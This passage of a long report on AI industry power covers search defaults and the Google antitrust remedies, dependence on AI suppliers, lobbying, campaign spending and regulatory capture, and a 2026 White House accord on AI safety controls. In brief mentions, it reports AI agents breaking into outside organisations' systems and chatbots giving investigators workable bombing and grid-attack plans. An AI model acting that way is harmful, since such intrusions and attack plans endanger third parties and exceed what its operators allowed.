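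Companies can also withhold data from people who might check on them. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, point out that governments and researchers need the companies' datasets to study problems such as online misinformation and algorithmic bias.

### Becoming the default

People rarely change the search engine that comes with a phone or browser. Many don't know there is a default, and others give up looking for the setting. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion to be the default, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American queries came through defaults that these contracts covered. Another 20% came from copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had installed themselves, so roughly 70% started from a Google default.

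MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's reply that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave their users the best experience. It may well have been the best search engine, but in 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option to make another one the default and still receive a share of Google's revenue, and Google refused. Google's rivals therefore had little chance to gather the data that might have made them better.

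An AI assistant can reach people through a button on a phone, a browser's address bar or a panel in an office program. An employer that already pays for the office software may get the assistant under the same contract, from a supplier its security staff have already approved. Software developers can similarly buy various labs' models through a cloud company's marketplace and add them to an existing bill, but the cloud company decides which models to list. Marciniak warns that a wide choice of models can hide dependence on a single cloud provider or distribution platform.

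A default matters less if people like a product enough to seek it out. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience before any phone maker built it in. But it was new, and people may not make the same effort once every phone has a fairly good assistant. If so, the company that chooses a phone's default assistant will decide which lab's safeguards apply to most of that phone's owners.

### What the search case did about AI

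In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. His final judgment, on 5 December 2025, also covers generative AI, because he did not want Google to use "the same anticompetitive playbook" again. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that the one-year limit on default contracts applies to Google's AI app as well as its search engine.

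| What the judge decided | What it means for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Default contracts can last only one year and cannot be exclusive | It can bid each year for Google's place on a phone |
| Google must share some search-index and user data with qualified competitors | It can use the data if it plans to compete with Google in search and meets security and privacy standards |
| Google must supply those competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years | It can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and fewer later, while it builds its own index |
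| Google may keep paying for default placement | It may have to outbid Google |
| Google keeps Chrome | It cannot buy the browser |

The remedy is weakest on payments. Suppose a default placement earns Google $10 a year per phone, before it pays the phone maker, and would earn a newcomer $4. Google can win every yearly auction by offering slightly more than $4, and still keep almost $6. A yearly auction helps only a challenger that earns more from each user than Google does or is willing to lose money for a while.

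Mehta thought AI companies had enough money to compete in this way, and worried that a ban on payments would hurt phone makers and browser companies. He acknowledged that those companies would have a reason to stay with Google, which could pay more. The Justice Department has appealed his refusal to ban the payments, arguing that he never determined whether competition could recover without a ban. The states that sued alongside it say Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

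The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that the committee advising on the remedy had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for a qualified competitor. Earlier that month Mehta had refused to suspend the data-sharing order because nobody could yet say what harm it would do. But the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a suspension again (MLex, 2026).

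Google has since complained that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the judge's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). It is also appealing the original finding. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on 21 October.

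On 16 July 2026 the European Union specified how Google must open 11 features of its Android operating system to competing AI services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Google has until July 2027 to comply fully, and must make anonymised search data available from January 2027. TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* reports Google's objection that outsiders could gain access to sensitive data and system functions.

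That risk is real, because an assistant that can operate a phone can also read what is on it. But the Commission's answer gives Google back some of its control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that five of the features are now open only to companies that pass a certification scheme run by Google. Before the decision, Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, had argued that it is much better to prevent a monopoly in AI services than to remedy one later, as American and European authorities had spent over a decade trying to do in search.

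### When a supplier's terms become rules

Google's licence for its Android apps shows how a supplier's terms can bind other companies. Phone makers need the Google Play Store, because customers expect it and Google's other apps won't run without it. Google charged no fee for the licence but required phone makers to put its search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome and the Google Search app. The licence allowed them to add competing browsers and search boxes, but only Samsung did, because manufacturers thought duplicate apps made a phone worse.

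A lab's terms of service can act as private rules for its customers. They may restrict research, set how long the lab keeps customers' data, forbid certain uses and allow the lab to suspend accounts. Marciniak considers such rules most dangerous when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them.

How easily a customer can replace a model depends on what the customer has built around it. A developer whose program summarises emails can often switch after a few changes and some testing. A hospital or bank that has adapted its records, security checks and staff training to one model faces a much larger job, so it will put up with stricter rules and higher prices before it switches.

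Individual users can open an account with a competitor and explain their preferences again, but losing months of corrections makes them slower to leave. Stanger complains that they cannot take their accumulated history with them, as they can take a phone number to another network, but goes too far in concluding that they have "no exit".

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 partners. Stanger thinks this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private company made the decision alone. Businesses that were not chosen had no public body to appeal to.

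Public offices can become dependent on a supplier too, and they have duties they cannot suspend while they look for another. Späth and Molinero Junior describe a "privatization-dependency loop" in the US federal government. An agency that lacks the skills for a complicated task hands it to a technology company. The agency then loses the ability to take the work back, which gives the company political influence that it uses to win more work. They contrast these technology companies with the United Fruit Company, which dominated parts of Central America in the early twentieth century but never ran the US government's own offices.

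An agency that keeps its records and makes its decisions on a company's systems plainly depends on that company. It is less certain that the company can turn this dependence into influence over policy, because the government is also a large customer and can change the law. This loop of dependence and influence is probably strongest where an agency has one supplier and few technical staff of its own, and weakest where several labs want the contract. A foreign government has less protection because it also depends on the US government to let the lab keep serving it, as the June 2026 export order showed.

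Dependence also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. A company can often cite commercial confidentiality to withhold information that a public body would normally have to justify keeping secret. A worker who wants to challenge a dismissal recommended by software may find that the employer cannot explain the recommendation.

### Whether users take the company's side

A company with millions of users may also gain political influence from them. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) calls this platform power. Companies have it when they are very large and set the terms on which many consumers reach goods, services or information. Consumers come to rely on the service, and politicians leave the company alone because they fear angering these consumers, who are also voters, rather than losing investment, as in Lindblom's account. This power depends on how far people have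 built the service into their daily lives, so the company doesn't need a monopoly, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Pepper Culpepper*.

Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* discusses two companies' attempts to use their users' loyalty to influence policy. Uber appealed to its passengers during a 2020 campaign in California over whether drivers should count as employees. Voters sided with Uber, but Uber and similar companies had also spent about $200 million on the campaign, so loyalty may not fully explain the result. Google used its services to urge Australians to oppose a law that would make it pay for news, but Australia passed the law anyway.

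The theory predicts that politicians will hesitate to regulate AI companies because the companies have so many users, but public opinion doesn't seem to give politicians much reason to hesitate. The poll that Austin cites found a large majority for independent safety standards, and the local votes on data centres went heavily against the industry. People evidently use AI without trusting the companies to regulate themselves.

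The theory may still hold for some kinds of regulation. A safety test before release makes people wait for a model they have never used, while a ban on an existing assistant would take away something they use every day. A poll about standards doesn't show how people would react to such a ban. AI companies therefore probably have more platform power against rules that would withdraw or worsen current products than against rules for future ones. But users have less reason to defend an assistant if a competitor offers a similar one, and an employee whose company chose the assistant may feel no loyalty to it.

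### Models the owner cannot switch off

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. The developer cannot switch off that copy, raise its price or read what people type into it. A licence may still restrict its use, but the developer will have trouble noticing a breach.

Some American companies use downloadable Chinese models, so they can turn down an American lab's terms and still have a useful model. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of such models from Alibaba. A House of Representatives report in November 2026 also described US firms adopting downloadable Chinese models.

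Downloading a model protects a company from later changes in the developer's terms, but the company can still come to depend on that model as much as on a rented one. If it rents computing power to run the model, it still has to follow the cloud provider's rules. If it wants the most capable models, it usually has to get them from a lab that doesn't publish its weights.

Running a model at home also removes the cloud provider. In May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced RTX Spark, a laptop chip that Stanger says can run a model with 120 billion parameters, or weights. At four bits each, the weights take up about 60 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have, so few people will be able to run such a model at first.

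Stanger also warns that running an assistant on a user's laptop doesn't necessarily give the user power over it. If the vendor writes the assistant's permissions and can revise them in an update, the user is still subject to the vendor's decisions. Users can avoid this only if they can choose the model and refuse updates. The same freedom lets a user remove a model's safeguards, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot recall the copies.

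## How the industry shapes the rules that govern it

AI companies have good reason to care who writes the laws that can bind them. Capture occurs when public rules or regulators shift towards the interests of the industry they govern. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal and wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him but warns against concluding that all regulation is futile. Frontier AI closely matches the conditions that the paper identifies as most likely to lead to capture: fast-changing technology, companies that know much more than regulators, and a few firms that hold most of the resources.

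It is easier to show that a company tried to influence a rule than that it succeeded. To prove regulatory capture, a critic has to show that the company wanted something and acted to get it, that officials decided differently as a result, and that the public was worse off for it. Filings and news reports document the company's aims and actions fairly well, but they seldom show why an official made a decision.

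### Counting the signs of capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods of capture into 27 types, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and hyping products. Seven experts drew up the list from earlier research and from news reports they discussed weekly for ten months. The researchers then applied it to 100 news articles, 25 from the group's own collection and 75 that Reuters published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of these methods, in all but 11 of the articles.

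Two readers labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44 and did not overlap at all for the other 35, so another team might get quite different counts. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the group's own articles but only 3% of those from Reuters.

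The definition is also very broad. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, for example by ignoring privacy or copyright rules. But breaking a rule doesn't change it in the company's favour, even if the company escapes punishment. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any of these methods changed a regulation, so the list is most useful as a guide to where to look.

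### Campaign money

AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The AI donors followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties.

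The table describes the main groups, using details from Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | General election, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
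| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI companies' political money a liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million for or against candidates, with $27.9 million on Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million on the side of stricter rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million. Either figure is about 2% of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) puts at $3.69 billion.

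These totals are probably much too low. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it seems to have used far more than the trackers recorded. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

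The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry's spending against Bores may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other state legislators may still have taken the defeat as a warning.

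After that primary, the groups mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their advertisements did not always mention what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". People who voted because of these advertisements expressed no opinion about AI, but the candidates may still remember who paid for them.

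Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided people's votes only in some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more weight, crediting the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about it. An NBC exit poll supports that reading, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though people may overstate a subject's importance when a pollster raises it.

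The Democratic wave explains most of these results more simply. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First offers the best comparison because it backed candidates of both parties for the same cause, and its winners were mostly Democrats. Money was generally a poor guide to victory. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) found that just 44% of outside spending in general-election races backed the winner.

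Campaign money can still affect policy without changing an election result, if a politician drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November, which implies that some feared them before. Nobody has measured this effect, which, like the fear of losing investment that Lindblom described, leaves researchers no open dispute to study.

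### Lobbying

Companies pay lobbyists to meet with people who already hold office. Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Figures compiled by Issue One, a political reform group, show that in the second quarter of 2026 Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet alone. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter.

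The newer companies' spending is growing faster. OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's totals are higher than Issue One's, so the two can't be combined into a single series. Andreessen Horowitz's spending doubled from $650,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.3 million in the third, according to Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), though its lobbying also covers cryptocurrency and tax.

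These sums are tiny for the companies. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1.97 million in revenue about every 22 minutes. Lobbying is therefore worth trying even when it will probably fail, and a company's spending is a poor measure of its influence. In July 2025, Axios observed that Nvidia was winning major decisions in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia later raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The article estimates that US export controls had cost the company $50 billion in sales to China.

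Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised and the offices it contacted. For example, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists discussed export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards with both chambers of Congress and the White House. The filings do not have to include the company's position or the official's reply, so they show who had access but not how anyone used it.

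### People who work on both sides

A former official can give a company contacts and a good sense of how decisions get made. The founding director of the Senate's AI Caucus now heads the AI practice of a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, Bloomberg Government reports. Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former aide to Donald Trump, as its president, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O became a shareholder and adviser at the lab Mistral.

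Moves between government and AI companies are easy to document, but their effect on policy is harder to establish. Companies want people who understand government, and governments want people who understand AI, so some people would switch sides even if nobody wanted favours. The greater worry is that an official may treat a company leniently because it could be a future employer. Testing this would require comparing the decisions of officials who later joined the industry with those of similar officials who didn't.

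An investor who advises the government while still investing has a more direct conflict. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found ten cases of people moving between industry and public office. In four of those cases, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, is the best-known investor in such a role. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* credits him with the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at his venture firm are also directors of the political group Innovation Council Action.

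None of this proves that Sacks gives his advice to make money. Someone who sincerely believes that regulation holds AI back would probably invest in AI companies and argue against regulating them. Since nobody can observe motives, conflict-of-interest rules usually require officials to disclose or sell their holdings whether or not they have done anything wrong. Presidential advisers also face little outside scrutiny. The Senate votes on department heads but not on White House advisers, who answer mainly to the president.

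### Expertise that legislators lack

Few legislators can judge technical claims about AI themselves, so they ask people who can, many of whom work for AI companies. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped short passages into themes and looked for assumptions that company witnesses and senators shared. Leach counts 21 witnesses but elsewhere writes that industry supplied "ten of sixteen", so industry's share was between 48% and 63%.

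Leach found that witnesses and senators often assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing American values. Leach argues that these ideas came from the industry and made strict regulation seem pointless or even unpatriotic. The remarks about cancer at two of the hearings fit this account well. Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

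The evidence on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the metaphor from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

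Leach coded the testimony alone and had no similar hearings without company witnesses to compare it with. The paper also treats the promised benefits as hype, a view that AI's progress since then has made much harder to defend. It shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but not who persuaded whom or whether the talk affected any bill.

Comparing successive drafts of a rule would be a better test, because it would show whether the changes match what companies asked for. Birhane and colleagues mention the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft. Critics say it became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Even there, a drafter might have removed a clause because a company correctly said it would not work.

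### The race with China

A government that believes it is in a race may see any rule that slows its own companies as helping its rivals. National interest was the third most common argument in the articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, after claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it creates red tape. Dally told the senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned them not to adopt China's "state-driven approach" to regulation.

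Gupta's warning does not fit well with the idea of a race, because if China regulates its companies more strictly than the United States does, stricter American rules would not necessarily give China an advantage.

Officials also probably didn't need the industry to tell them about China. Senator Chris Coons raised the subject at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified, and Chinese labs are real competitors. The argument doesn't lead to a single policy, since Nvidia and the labs can both use it in their dispute over chip exports. Officials still have to decide which company to believe, though rivalry with China probably makes them more willing to listen to AI companies in general.

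### When a rule suits a company

A rule can benefit a company and still be right. Anthropic's $40 million in support of regulation is a good example. Earle (2026) reports in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see the spending as an attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the paper that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Sacks has made a similar charge against Amodei's proposals. Critics call it capture whether companies oppose regulation or support it, so the label alone does little to show whether a rule is right.

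The details of a rule are more informative. An expensive licence that every developer must buy would hurt newcomers most and protect the established labs. Testing requirements that apply only to the largest models would cost Anthropic money but would not affect most newcomers. It also helps to ask whether independent experts want the same rule, and whether the company keeps supporting it once it becomes costly.

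Disagreement among companies makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture the government. Public First and its allies, who want stricter rules, outspent Leading the Future's side in the recorded totals. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a good part of the money for stricter rules came from an AI lab and its staff. Companies that disagree about how strict the rules should be may still share an interest in rules that let them keep building, and people who want development to stop have no backer of comparable size.

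### The fight over state AI laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, so American states began to write their own. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz objected that differing state laws would make compliance difficult, and Leading the Future made a single set of national rules one of its main aims. The complaint has some merit, since a model that serves the whole country cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents of federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law on the same subject, replied that blocking state laws before Congress had acted would leave people with very little protection.

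In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, and Amodei publicly opposed this ban on enforcement. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as a ban on state regulation. Schneier argues in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from South Dakota to California.

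Nobody knows how much companies spent on the fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws, because lobbying reports do not split the total by issue. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is the clearest single expense, since he had co-written the kind of state law the group wanted to override. Congress had still not passed a pre-emption law by the midterms.

The companies did best when the decision lay with one president and a few advisers, and worst when a hundred senators had to vote in public. This fits the view that access works better on decisions that few people make and few voters notice, but does not prove it, because Trump already favoured light regulation and the senators had also heard from state officials who wanted to keep their powers.

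The next attempt will probably be a compromise. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. The new law would require tests for the most powerful models and place narrower limits on state laws, but Trump would still have to sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but doubts that the midterms will end the patchwork of state laws. The 2025 ban would have freed companies from state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it was easy to see that it favoured the companies. If a new law gives them a single set of rules and requires them to pass tests in return, it will be much harder to call it regulatory capture, even though they lobbied for part of it.

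## Why regulators act late

Rules for AI arrive late for several reasons besides lobbying. Models improve faster than legislatures pass laws. The labs hold most of the information a regulator would need, and the agencies have few people who could check it. Governments also fear that a strict rule would drive away investment or cause their country to lose its lead in AI.

### A problem older than AI

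In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised on untarred roads.

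*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, calls much the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

AI leaves regulators less time between acting too early and acting too late. A US House of Representatives task force published its proposals for AI policy in December 2024. Less than two years later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals had been "rendered obsolete" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Johnson blamed the pace of the technology, but also a political problem, an "elusive" consensus.

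Meanwhile, redirecting the industry is becoming more expensive. A law that sharply cut demand for computing in 2030 would endanger many of Anthropic's long-term contracts and the loans that depend on them.

### What officials can find out

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model once it is on sale. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that its staff had posed as attackers and obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots. Each took less than 12 hours, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). But investigators can't test a model this way while a lab is still developing it, and they don't normally see what the lab's staff are worried about. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it took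 a newspaper report to reveal that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

The US Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Labs take part voluntarily, and the government keeps the testing secret. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

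The comparison is a little unfair, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and inspects factories around the world. But $10 million is also tiny next to the revenue of the companies the centre tests. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and companies spent 13 times as much on AI lobbying in Washington in 2025. An agency doesn't have to rely on tax money alone. Drug companies pay more than half of the FDA's drug budget through fees, and Congress could charge AI labs in the same way, though an agency that depends on its industry's fees gives critics another reason to suspect capture.

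Besides the difficulty with money, regulators have to compete with other employers for people who understand frontier models. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify* who have since changed jobs, one joined the California office that receives the labs' incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI.

American agencies have also lost legal power. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. An agency that stretches an old, vague statute to cover AI is therefore more likely to lose in court, and has to wait for Congress to write a new one.

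### Washington since January 2025

A government held back mainly by ignorance would try to learn as much as it could before deciding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), took this approach by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed another, under which labs share advanced models with the government voluntarily. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the new order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026).

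Officials have been fairly open about their reasons. The administration named its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and warned that if local opposition to data centres continued, "they'll be forced to go overseas or other locations". His warning is a very clear example of the fear of losing investment that Lindblom attributed to governments.

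The argument about China is weaker. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead risks less by being cautious than one that is barely ahead.

Trump did mention the information problem, saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But Austin recounts that in September 2026 he threatened the labs with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, which he could do without inspecting any models. The federal government's delay in regulating AI therefore looks mostly like a choice. The shortage of staff and information matters more for future regulation, because a president who wanted strict rules would have very few people ready to enforce them.

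### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control set out in the accord's one page of text.

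| Layer | What it should do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | The company's staff |
| Internal checks | Make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | An internal team |
| External audit | Assess whether the controls work | An independent auditor or evaluator |
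| Board oversight | Receive reports from the staff and both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | An independent committee of the company's directors |

All the reports therefore go to the company's own board. Zuckerberg described this as a strength, saying the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). But Zuckerberg and Musk control enough votes to replace any director who took an alarming report more seriously than they liked. The committees are likely to be more independent at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a foundation and a trust choose most or all of the directors.

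The accord also has no public enforcer and no penalty for breaking it. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that binds federal agencies, but its purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The accord may change less than it seems to, because several signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to its text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

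In early December each company promised to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

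The deadlines make it easier to hold the companies to the accord. From 1 January anyone can ask which of the six has not hired an auditor, and a company that missed the date while its rivals met it would be embarrassed. An undemanding auditor would be much harder to notice, because each company picks its own and no public body inspects the auditors' work.

### An inquiry and a task force

The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had attended it, revealed that his agency had opened an inquiry several weeks earlier into the harm AI might do to consumers. The inquiry covered several of the companies that had just signed. Because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can take them to court, its inquiry comes closer to accountability, in Bovens's sense, than anything in the accord.

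A few days later Trump made Ferguson a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members. Another vice chair is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future.

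Ferguson now has to question the labs in one job and cooperate with them in the other. His superior, Trump, has strong views on the subject, and the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. An FTC chairman who pressed the labs harder than Trump wanted could therefore lose his post. One FTC official described the agency's attitude as "We need to win this SI race absolutely".

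Austin suspects that the inquiry could serve as a threat against labs that try to slow down together. The labs have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be illegally restricting competition. The accord seems to permit cooperation, since it calls for the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. But it is not a law, and officials who want the labs to go faster could still decide that some kinds of cooperation are a conspiracy.

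### A standards body paid for by the labs

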